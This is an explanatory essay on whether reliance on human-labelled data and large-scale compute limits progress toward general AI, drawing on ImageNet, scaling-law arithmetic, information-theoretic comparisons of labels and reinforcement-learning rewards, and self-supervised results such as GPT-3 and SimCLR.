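# Is supervised learning on very large computers what limits progress toward general AI?

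## The argument and the terms it uses

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a skill from data rather than following rules written by a person, as older programs did. Most of today's well-known AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a network, a developer runs data through it, measures how far the output is from a target, and adjusts every parameter slightly to shrink the gap. After millions or billions of these steps, a network that began with random parameters can name the objects in a photograph or write computer code.

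A long-standing argument about the limits of AI holds that AI systems learn mainly from examples that people have labeled with the right answers, that they do so on very large machines, and that this dependence holds back progress toward general AI. General AI here means a system that can do nearly all intellectual tasks as well as a competent person, including tasks that nobody trained it for. The argument combines a claim about human supervision with a claim about computing power, and the two need separate treatment because evidence can support one and refute the other.

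### Three ways to train a model

Supervised learning trains a model on inputs paired with correct outputs, so that it learns to produce those outputs. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026), an essay on what AI suggests about human learning, uses the standard example of a collection of photographs, each marked "cat" or "non-cat". Each mark is a label, a correct answer that a person attached to an example for training. The model guesses the label, and a program compares the guess with the correct answer and adjusts the model's parameters. The model is ultimately judged by how well it does on photographs that were not in the collection.

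In self-supervised learning, a model learns from unlabeled data by predicting hidden or later parts of it from the rest. Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra give an example in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), using a sentence in which one animal chases another in the savanna and both animals are blanked out. To fill the blanks well, the model has to treat lions and cheetahs as likely hunters and antelopes as likely prey, and cats and mice as more likely in a sentence about a kitchen. The original sentence contains the answer, so nobody needs to write one. Language models mostly train on a similar task, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

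In reinforcement learning, the model acts and training adjusts it according to a reward. A chess program, for example, plays a whole game and then receives a reward based only on whether it won or lost, with no information about which moves were good. Over many games, training makes the moves that tend to lead to wins more frequent. A reward is verifiable when a program can compute it by checking the result, such as who won a chess game or whether code passes its tests.

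Developers combine these methods in stages. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training a language model. It consists mostly of next-word prediction on large text collections and produces a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, using supervised examples, human preferences or reinforcement learning. Image models can follow a similar sequence. Facebook's SEER, which LeCun and Misra describe, was trained first on a billion unlabelled Instagram pictures and then on a labelled collection. It then named the object correctly in 84.2% of test images. The term "supervised" therefore applies to individual stages of SEER's training rather than to the whole system.

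Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It is roughly the number of processors times their speed times how long they run.

### ImageNet and AlexNet

The argument once described the state of the art quite accurately. The best example is a contest in recognising objects in photographs.

The contest drew on ImageNet, a collection that by August 2014 held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how people labelled it. The organisers collected candidate pictures by querying search engines in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Each worker saw the definition of a category and a set of pictures, and marked those that contained the object. Because workers make mistakes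 and disagree, several voted on each picture. In every category, at least ten people voted on a first sample, and an algorithm used their votes to work out how much agreement the remaining pictures needed. A picture of a Burmese cat might need five voters, and a picture of a cat far fewer. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand, they found five errors. From 2012 the contest's training set had 1,281,167 images in 1,000 categories. PASCAL VOC, the older contest that the organisers used as a model, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010.

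The 2012 winner is now generally called AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters, trained on two graphics processors (chips designed for video games that are also good at the arithmetic of neural networks). Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the images. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was missing from the model's five best guesses. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, and the winning entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, built on older methods, had an error rate of 26.2%.

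AlexNet's three creators accurately called their method "purely supervised learning". The network output a probability for each of 1,000 categories, and adding another would have required someone to collect and label more photographs. They said that processor memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate limited the network's size, and they expected better results simply from faster chips and bigger datasets. In the prologue to a 2017 reprint, they explained that the neural networks of the 1980s had disappointed because, although the training algorithm already existed, the networks "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

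### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. AI systems learn a task from examples to which people have attached the correct answers.
2. Each new task, and each unusual case of an old one, takes new labelled examples.
3. General AI would have to cope with an open-ended range of tasks and cases, and people cannot label them all.
4. So the supply of labels limits progress toward general AI.
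5. To make a system more accurate, developers need more data and a larger network, and training compute grows far faster than accuracy does.
6. Hardware improves more slowly than that, so each further gain costs more, until nobody will pay for it.
7. So computing power limits progress toward general AI.

The best-known statement of steps 1 to 4 is a 2021 post by LeCun and Misra, who called supervised learning "a bottleneck for building more intelligent generalist models". They agreed that it produces excellent specialists, but argued that nobody can label everything in the world and that some tasks, such as translating languages with few written resources, lack enough labelled data. They also thought that labels teach the wrong sort of thing. A small child who has seen a few drawings of cows will recognise any cow, whereas a system trained on many labelled photographs may fail on a cow lying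 on a beach. In their view, the child has background knowledge of how the world works, learned mostly by observation.

They proposed self-supervised learning instead, which already worked for text. It worked less well for images, because a model can give a probability to every word in a vocabulary, but nobody can list every picture that might fill a gap. So even in 2021, the two were criticising a method that language researchers had partly abandoned.

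Levine (2021), in *Understanding the World Through Action*, also arrived at the label problem, but he started from the observation that large general-purpose models trained on large datasets tend to beat hand-engineered ones. Anything that keeps the dataset small therefore becomes the bottleneck, and the dataset stays small if a person has to label every item. Both versions of the argument depend mainly on premises 1 and 2. If a system can learn a new task without new labels, step 4 no longer follows.

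Steps 5 to 7 rest on measurement. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, started from what statistical theory predicts. Error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so a model that is to be *k* times better needs at least *k*² times the data. The networks in question have more parameters than training examples, and must grow as the data grows, so the parameters increase by *k*² as well. Training cost goes with the product of the two:

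compute ∝ parameters × data ∝ *k*² × *k*² = *k*⁴

In theory, halving the error should take at least 16 times the compute (2 to the power of 4). In practice, a review of 1,058 research papers found an exponent of 9 for ImageNet, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. At an exponent of 9, halving the error takes about 500 times the compute, and the interval runs from 128 times to about 15,000. For object detection, picking out names in text, and translation, a cruder measure based on hardware records gave exponents of around 50.

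Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, their version for general readers, that NASNet-A, a 2018 model, had half AlexNet's error rate and used more than 1,000 times the compute. Better chips accounted for a factor of six of that increase. The rest came from using more processors or running them for longer, which raises the cost in proportion.

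The same article projects that a system with 5% error on ImageNet would cost $100 billion to train, but that price is inconsistent with its headline exponent of 9. The best error rate in 2020 was 11.5% (counting only a model's first guess, a stricter measure than the one AlexNet's contest used), at a training cost of around $1 million. With an exponent of 9, going from 11.5% to 5% takes about 1,800 times the compute, which would cost about $1.8 billion. The projected price is more than 50 times that. Reaching $100 billion requires an exponent of about 14, which is the estimate for ImageNet from the cruder hardware records.

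Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such a bill. They offered the extrapolation to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become. Their data cover only results that researchers happened to publish, and the newer models used more compute but also differed in many other respects. Compute explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance. Error on a benchmark is also very different from general AI. Getting from step 6 to step 7 requires the added assumption that general AI lies further along a curve of this kind, which the data on photographs cannot establish.

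The two halves of the argument are also in tension. LeCun and Misra value self-supervised learning because it lets a model train on orders of magnitude more data. But compute rises with the product of parameters and data, so a developer who avoids the shortage of labels this way spends more on computing.

### Two readings of "supervised"

Whether human supervision limits progress depends a good deal on what counts as supervision. In the narrow sense, it means labels, which are answers that people made for training. In the broad sense, it includes any target that people produced for any reason, including ordinary text. A cooking blogger wasn't trying to train anything, but a model that predicts the next word of the recipe is still learning to match what a person wrote.

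| What the model trains on | Where the target comes from | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph marked "cat" | A paid worker marked it for training | Supervised | Supervised |
| A question with an expert's model answer | The expert wrote it for training | Supervised | Supervised |
| A web page with the next word hidden | Somebody wrote the page for other readers | Not supervised | Supervised |
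| Games of chess against itself | The rules of chess settle who won | Not supervised | Not supervised |

Rothschild defends a usage wider than either. He counts next-word prediction as supervised learning in a straightforward sense, with labels that a program takes from raw text. He finds the same mechanism in game-playing systems that learn to predict how promising a position is, using their own later estimates as targets. In each case, something scores the guess and so shows how to correct it. This usage suits his interest in the mechanism of learning, but it is too wide for a question about human input, because it puts a chess program that has never used a human game in the same class as AlexNet. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, keeps to the literal sense. Rothschild quotes his September 2025 remark that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature",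 and concedes that this is probably true of the literal sense.

The narrow and broad readings can lead to different verdicts. If developers stopped buying labels altogether and their models kept improving just as fast, that would refute the narrow claim. The broad claim could still be true, because those models might still depend on a slowly growing stock of human writing, or might never get far beyond what people have written down.

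Neither reading covers the human work of choosing what a system should aim at. Levine notes that in reinforcement learning a person usually has to specify the reward by hand, and that people also design the prediction tasks of self-supervised learning, often with a lot of insight into the field. He suspects that this design work could be the next bottleneck. However, it is a different job from supplying a system with answers, and either could be in short supply without the other.

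### What makes an input the limiting factor

"Bottleneck" is a loose term, so here the limiting factor means the input whose increase would speed progress most if the others were held fixed. If progress is some function *f*(*H*, *C*, *M*) of human supervision *H*, compute *C* and methods *M*, the test is to compare *f*(10*H*, *C*, *M*), *f*(*H*, 10*C*, *M*) and *f*(*H*, *C*, 10*M*). The factor of ten is arbitrary. Using the same factor for each input is also a choice, and a developer who asks what an extra million dollars would buy may get a different ranking. Methods have no natural unit, so an improvement in methods is usually expressed as the amount of compute it saves.

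More compute can sometimes substitute for more labelled data, and better methods for more compute. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* provides an approximate example of the first. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%. Training five such networks on the same labelled images and averaging their predictions reduced it to 16.4%, with roughly five times the training compute and no additional labels. Training one network first on the whole of ImageNet as it then stood, some 15 million labelled images, and then on the contest's set gave nearly the same improvement, to 16.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the network with more labels also had an extra layer and must have taken more compute to train. On methods, Thompson and colleagues estimate that three years of better algorithms did as much for ImageNet as a tenfold increase in computing power, though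 they were unsure whether this holds for the very best systems.

In other cases no replacement is possible. Thompson and colleagues simulated a prediction problem with 1,000 candidate variables, of which only ten mattered. One model used ten variables picked by an imaginary expert, nine of them right and one wrong. It improved quickly with the first observations and then stopped. More data could not help, because the model lacked one of the variables that mattered, but swapping in that variable would let it improve again. A model that included all 1,000 variables did not have this limit, but it needed 1,500 observations to do as well as a perfectly specified model did with 15. A standard technique that penalises superfluous variables cut the 1,500 observations to 175, but saved much less on computation.

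The effect of a bottleneck depends on whether other inputs can substitute for the scarce one. If they can, progress continues but takes more resources. Otherwise, it stops until someone supplies the missing input.

What limits progress also changes over time. According to work that Thompson and colleagues cite, neural networks still ran so slowly in 2009 that researchers had to use smaller models or fewer training examples. Another million labelled photographs would have been almost no use to them. Graphics processors then sped up training, by a factor of 5 to 15 at first and more than 35 by 2012, and labelled photographs became what researchers most needed.

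## Theory: how much a label, a predicted word and a reward can teach

Labels are slow to produce because a person has to make each one. How much that matters depends on how much a model learns from each label, and whether it can learn as much from signals that take no human time. We can use information theory to compare labels with these other signals, but the numbers are easy to overinterpret.

### Counting bits

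Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning that something with probability *p* is true yields −log₂ *p* bits, so less likely facts yield more. If a photograph is equally likely to belong to any of 1,000 categories, its label carries log₂(1000), or about 10 bits, which is the highest possible average for 1,000 categories. A model that already gives the right category a 90% chance gets only 0.15 bits from the label.

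The training labels in the ImageNet contest total about 12.8 million bits, at 10 bits each. That is 1.6 megabytes, less than many phones use to store one photograph.

A pass/fail reward carries less. If the model passes with probability *p*, the reward carries on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂(1−*p*)

bits. This peaks at 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and falls to about 0.08 bits when *p* is 0.01, because a failure that was almost certain is hardly news. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, compares the two signals in *bits per sample*, using a question with a one-token answer. His formulas give these values:

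| Chance that the model answers correctly | Bits from a label | Bits from a pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

A reward cannot reveal more about the right answer than a label does, because anyone who has the right answer can work out whether a guess passes. The reward appears to teach more in the last row because the middle column gives the surprise of a single outcome, while the right-hand column gives an average over passes and failures.

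How long a model spends in each row matters more. Patel assumes, following the scaling laws, that every tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. If so, a model that starts from nothing spends most of its training in the top rows or above them. He imagines teaching a model to finish "The sky is" by reward alone. It tries "halcyon", learns only that this is wrong, and keeps guessing from a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, whereas one label would have supplied "blue". In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blogger tested a similar task with 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and *N*. The results fitted the prediction that the model needs a fixed number of attempts with labels, but a number proportional to *N* with pass/fail rewards.

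Next-word prediction gives a model a training signal at every token. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates how much information this signal carries in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. That drops to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and is closer to 3 for most of training, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

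At 3 bits per token, a training text of 10,000 tokens provides 30,000 bits. If the model instead writes 10,000 tokens in an attempt at a maths problem, and a program marks the final answer right or wrong, the mark provides at most 1 bit, or 0.08 bits if the model passes 1% of the time. The text therefore provides between 30,000 and 370,000 times as much information for a broadly similar amount of arithmetic. Writing is also slower, because the model has to produce tokens one after another but can process an existing text in parallel.

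### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun made this comparison at the 2016 NIPS conference, as Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) recounts. He said that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. In 2019 he changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised". His slides for a later talk, *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (2022), give figures for all three: a few bits for some samples in reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions in self-supervised learning.

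The millions of bits refer to video, where the model predicts whole frames. At 3 bits per token, a text would need more than 300,000 tokens to provide one million bits.

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed the picture at the 2017 conference, along with a method for getting a reward from every attempt. If a robot arm aims for one spot and reaches another, the method treats the second spot as the goal, so the robot learns from the failed attempt how to reach that spot.

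LeCun's own slides also weaken the count, because they imply that many of those millions of bits are not worth learning. He points out that the world is only partly predictable, and complains that a model which generates video has to predict every detail of it. He prefers a design that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and can drop irrelevant details.

### A million times less information

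Ord applied this arithmetic to how developers now train language models. Between 2018 and 2023, developers made progress mainly by scaling up pre-training, and since then they have moved towards reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. One right-or-wrong mark per 10,000 tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits of information per token.

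Longer tasks further reduce the information available per token. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, let OpenAI's o3 model use about 16 million tokens on each task in one of its test suites. Ord considers a million output tokens a reasonable guess for an attempt at the harder tasks, so the reward would provide at most a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that an hour of reinforcement learning makes between a thousand and a million times less information available to a model than an hour of pre-training.

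He checks his figure for pre-training against GPT-4, which he estimates has 10¹² parameters and was trained on 10¹³ tokens. At 30 bits per parameter, that comes to 3 bits of storage per token, which matches his figure. The match is weak evidence, because a parameter that takes up 30 bits of memory doesn't necessarily hold 30 bits of knowledge. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman cites work that found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, which would mean 0.2 bits per token. Even at that lower figure the gap is still large, since 0.2 bits is 200,000 times a millionth of a bit.

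Schulman also gives a short proof for policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. These methods make everything in an attempt more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below. Each update has two parts:

update = (direction that makes this attempt more likely) × (reward − average reward)

The direction of the update depends only on what the model wrote, so any information about which answers earn a reward must come from the second part, a single number. If that number can take *B* different values, it carries at most log₂ *B* bits. With eight possible grades, the limit is 3 bits, regardless of the length of the attempt or the size of the model.

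The proof sets an upper limit on how much a reward can teach, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing because its reward never varies. Schulman adds that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. A system that also learned to predict the consequences of its actions could learn much more from the same attempt. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur who has already run one company. Whether it succeeded is one bit of information, and she learned very little of what she knows from that bit.

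Reinforcement learning has worked, but Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information makes the resulting abilities narrow. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at Go and at Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord expects further reinforcement learning to produce deep skill in the areas developers choose, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Counting bits cannot test this hypothesis about breadth.

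### Which bits matter

The count treats all bits as equally useful. But in pre-training, a model has to predict even the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, to use Ord's own example, whereas a reward concerns the skill the developer wants.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay its writer labels speculative, builds a fuller reply on this. It observes that reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, sometimes with strong gains after ten, whereas ten steps of pre-training achieve next to nothing. The essay's explanation is that a reward carries very little information, but all of it is about success. When a model instead learns to predict every token of a solution, on this account, most of the resulting adjustment concerns phrasing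 and other incidentals, and the part that bears on whether the solution works gets lost.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested a similar idea by restricting how much a model could store. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained only a small number of added parameters. With 13 added parameters (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 added parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Their explanation is that *k* attempts at a problem yield at most *k* × H(*R*) bits, where H(*R*) is the average information in one reward, and that nearly all of these bits are relevant. A worked solution contains far more information but doesn't mark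 which parts matter.

The model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes, so the rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits. Most of the improvement fit into the 208 bits that the 13 parameters hold, so the amount of information in a signal is a poor guide to how much a model gains from it.

A gain that fits into 26 bytes can hardly consist of newly learned mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by making answers longer. Qwen's pre-training data may also have included similar problems, and models from Meta's Llama family needed about ten times as many trained parameters for the same performance. The starting score is also uncertain, because another table in the paper, with a baseline from earlier work, lists the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before this training and at 91.8%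 after training 13 parameters on harder problems. The tests covered only mathematics.

Schulman's experiments support this. He trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. An add-on with 3 million parameters did as well as retraining the whole model. He also calculates that R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model with rewards alone, made 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, that is 5.3 million bits, which is less than half the information in ImageNet's labels and about as much as 1.8 million tokens of text provide, or roughly fifteen novels.

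So a small amount of reward can improve a model a lot, but only from a good starting point. The 2026 essay acknowledges that reinforcement learning works when the finished skill lies a few bits away from what the base model can already do, and that it could not teach a model language from scratch. This counts against the narrow reading of the claim about human supervision, because rewards can replace many of the labels that developers would otherwise buy. But it also gives the claim some support, because whatever rewards are too sparse to teach must come from pre-training on human writing.

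### Getting more from each attempt

Developers can also try to get more than one bit from each attempt, for example by giving partial credit, as Ord mentions. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Grading every step would also help, since a solution that goes wrong at the end may have begun well, but a person or program has to judge whether an unfinished answer is on the right track. *RAPID* (2025), a paper on training small language models, leaves out step-by-step rewards for this reason, citing DeepSeek's difficulties in making that prediction.

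Another option is to keep the single score and choose the attempts more carefully. *EPIG-Tree* (Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi, 2026) splits attempts into branches partway through, at the points where another branch should give the most information about the right update per unit of compute. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, this method won 85% of games, against 79% with ordinary attempts. Written criticism can also carry more information than a score. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a system that learned from written critiques of its failures needed less than half as many steps to converge. The paper attributes this to the extra information in the critiques, but it assumes the critiques add information and does not measure how much.

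The densest feedback comes from a stronger model that grades every token the weaker one writes, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes. This restores a signal at each token, but someone must first train the stronger model. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues caution in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it is still unclear when such feedback helps and when it harms.

### Tasks the model can almost do

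All these methods get their information from attempts, so they depend on the pass rate. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs 10 million tokens, on average, to produce one success. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts needs 10 billion. A single worked solution from a person would provide a success immediately. Human answers and compute can therefore substitute for each other here, and the pass rate determines how much compute one answer replaces.

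Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed when this kind of training pays. Their theory turns on one ratio:

ξ = *H* / E[*T*]

*H* is the number of tokens the model may write, and E[*T*] is the average number it needs, before training, to reach a correct solution. If the model may write 2,000 tokens and needs 4,000 on average, ξ is 2,000/4,000, or 0.5. As ξ approaches zero, successes become so rare that the number of attempts required grows without limit. When ξ is around 1, successes are frequent enough to learn from and the outcomes still vary. When ξ is large, the model nearly always succeeds and each round of training adds less.

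They measured the learning signal in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems. In the example they show, the signal was almost absent below a ratio of 0.8 and strongest at about 1.5 to 1.8. They then trained two of the models with different token limits. Accuracy rose sharply near a ratio of 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5, and overall they recommend a ratio between 1.5 and 2. A tight limit can also lower accuracy by cutting answers off, so better learning may not explain the whole rise.

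The theory also assumes that earlier solutions earn higher rewards. Wachi and colleagues leave open whether it holds when the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, which is the common case. The theory also excludes problems that the base model can never solve. The case for human answers is strongest for these problems, because no number of attempts will produce a first success.

### How much data a bigger model can save

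In pre-training, the trade is between compute and text. The standard formula comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a language model called Chinchilla:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token on average. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. *A*, *B* and the exponents are fitted to measurements, with *a* about 0.34 and *b* about 0.28.

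If a developer has already divided a compute budget well between model size and data, how much less data could they use by making the model infinitely large?

1. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest where a small shift from one to the other makes no difference, which happens when *a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ.
2. The size penalty is then *b*/*a* times the data penalty, so the two together equal (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*ᵇ.
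3. An infinitely large model has no size penalty. It can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, *D*′, for which *B*/*D*′ᵇ = (1 + *b*/*a*) × *B*/*D*ᵇ.
4. Hence *D*/*D*′ = (1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*) = 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5.

Patel rounds this to 10 in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and uses it to argue that larger models alone could not match the efficiency of human learners.

The result doesn't depend on *A*, *B* or *E*, and moderate changes to the exponents make little difference. With both at 0.35, the saving is about 7 times. The starting point matters much more. A developer who trains a smaller model on extra text, so that it needs less compute to run, begins with a larger size penalty. If that penalty is twice the data penalty, the saving is 3^3.57, or about 50 times. The calculation also assumes that the two penalties do not interact, that the formula holds far beyond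 the sizes anyone has trained, that the text is new and of the same kind, and that the training method stays the same. A better method could change the constants and exponents, and therefore the result.

The same formula predicts how much less extra compute would help if text ran out. With unlimited text, and compute divided well between model size and data, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss (everything above *E*), and a hundred times removes 51%. If the text has run out and all the extra compute goes into a larger model, those figures fall to about 25% and 36%, and no amount of compute can remove more than 45%. Extra compute would therefore keep helping for a while after the text ran out, but less and less. None of this text is labeled, so the limit is relevant to the broad claim about human supervision but not to the narrow one.

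### Can faster computers replace labels?

Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, asks whether a fast enough machine could make labelling unnecessary. He imagines a small set of labelled examples and a large set of *n* unlabelled ones, all from two classes. The machine tries every possible way of labelling the large set, trains a model on each, and keeps the model that does best on the small set. There are 2ⁿ ways to label *n* examples, and a machine that is *L* times faster still needs 2ⁿ/*L* units of time, so a billionfold speed-up allows for only 30 more examples in the same time. A quantum computer could at best cut the number of trials to about the square root, 2^(n/2), which still grows exponentially. He concludes that the problem is manageable only with structure, such as a stated goal, defined classes and some trustworthy labels.

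The calculation is correct, but nobody trains models this way, so we can learn little about real systems from the number of combinations. A better reason for his conclusion is that the small set is the machine's only evidence about which labelling is right, and its 100 two-way labels contain at most 100 bits. A great many labellings of the large set would fit those 100 labels equally well, and even an infinitely fast machine would have no way to choose among these labellings unless it had some other reason to prefer one.

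Makrehchi does not discuss the case where a program can check each answer. The machine can then settle each question separately, so 100 yes/no questions need at most 100 checks, whereas his search has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to try. In this case, more computing power produces more correct answers without a person labelling them.

The exponential growth can return within a single long answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50,000 possible texts of 10,000 tokens, and checking them at random would have almost no chance of finding a proof. The search is feasible because the base model already writes plausible proofs. This ability is structure in Makrehchi's sense, and it comes largely from human text.

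A checker also needs a standard of correctness. In Morris and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, a program compares the model's final answer with one stored in the dataset. This answer is a label, though much shorter than a worked solution. One set of tests can check any number of attempts at writing code without a stored solution, but somebody still has to decide what the code should do and write tests for it.

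## Experiments on learning without labels

If progress depends on labels, models trained without them should do clearly worse than models trained with them. Since 2019, researchers have tested this on text, images, speech and video. They pre-train a model on unlabelled data, give it few labels or none, and compare it with a model trained on many.

### How a program makes targets from raw data

To prepare text for next-word prediction, a program cuts it into tokens and uses each token as the answer to a question about the ones before it. With the sentence "The soup needs more salt", and one token per word, training goes like this:

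1. The model receives "The" and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. The program looks up the real next token, "soup", and computes the loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to "soup". With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 if *p* was 1% and 0.7 if it was 50%.
3. Training adjusts the parameters so that *p* would be slightly higher next time.
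4. The same happens with "The soup" and "needs", then with "The soup needs" and "more", and so on.

During training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a passage at once, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 999 targets without anyone having to read or label it. When a summary follows an article, or an English translation follows a French sentence, the model can predict the next tokens well only if it can summarise or translate to some extent.

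Pictures have no vocabulary to choose from, so many image methods train a network to match two altered views of one picture. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, describe a Google method of this kind called SimCLR:

1. A program takes *N* unlabelled pictures and makes two versions of each by random cropping, colour changes and blurring.
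2. The network turns each of the 2*N* versions into a list of numbers.
3. Training makes the lists for two versions of the same picture more alike, compared with the lists for all the other versions.

The loss for a version *a* whose partner is *b* is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(*a*, *b*)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(*a*, *k*)/τ) ]

sim measures how alike two lists are, *k* runs over every version except *a*, and τ is a constant that sets how much similar but wrong matches count. With 4,096 pictures, the network has to find the one right match among 8,191 candidates.

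People still design the alterations. Two crops of the same picture usually have similar colours, so if cropping were the only alteration, the network could match them by colour and learn little about objects. Changing the colours as well removes this shortcut.

Without the other pictures in the formula, the network could match every pair perfectly by producing the same list for every picture. Meta's DINO methods prevent this differently. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) explains that a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that sees another version of the picture, and that the teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's.

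### GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a model could learn tasks from next-word prediction alone. The model, OpenAI's GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It had no training on the test tasks. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, it scored 55 on a measure of overlap with human answers. This equalled or beat three of four older systems that had learned from more than 127,000 labelled questions and answers, though the best supervised system was close to the human score of 89. When Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" after an article to get a summary, the results were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

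GPT-3 used nearly the same method as GPT-2 on a far larger scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. On CoQA, the best system trained on the task's labels scored 90.7. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, so more text and compute had closed about three quarters of the gap between GPT-2 and supervised training without any labels for the task. With a few solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 85.0. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic with facts from a passage, it scored only 36.5, against 89.1 for the best supervised system.

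These results contradict the premise that each new task needs new labelled examples. Supervised systems still did better on both tests, so the results don't show that labels had become useless.

### Fewer labels for images and speech

SimCLR allows a more direct test, because ImageNet already has labels and researchers can simply withhold most of them. Chen and colleagues pre-trained networks on all 1.28 million contest images without labels, then continued training with the labels of 1% or 10% of them. One percent is about 13 pictures per category. The table shows how often the right category was among the network's five best guesses:

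| Training | With 1% of labels | With 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, labels only | 48.4% | 80.4% |
| Standard network, SimCLR first | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| Network four times as wide, SimCLR first | 85.8% | 92.6% |

A single AlexNet network reached 81.8% with all the labels, and the wide SimCLR network beat that with 1% of them. Part of the improvement came from eight years of better network design. The first two rows of the table use the same network, and pre-training improves its score by 27 points with 1% of the labels but only 7 with 10%.

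The wide network has about 16 times as many parameters as the standard one. With 1% of the labels, it came within two points of the standard network with 10%, so the larger network made up for most of the difference between having 1% and 10% of the labels. When Chen and colleagues froze what SimCLR had learned and trained only a simple classifier on top, they also needed the wide network to match a standard network trained on all the labels. Pre-training the standard network on 128 cores of Google's AI chips took about 1.5 hours per 100 passes through the images, and the full schedule was 1,000 passes.

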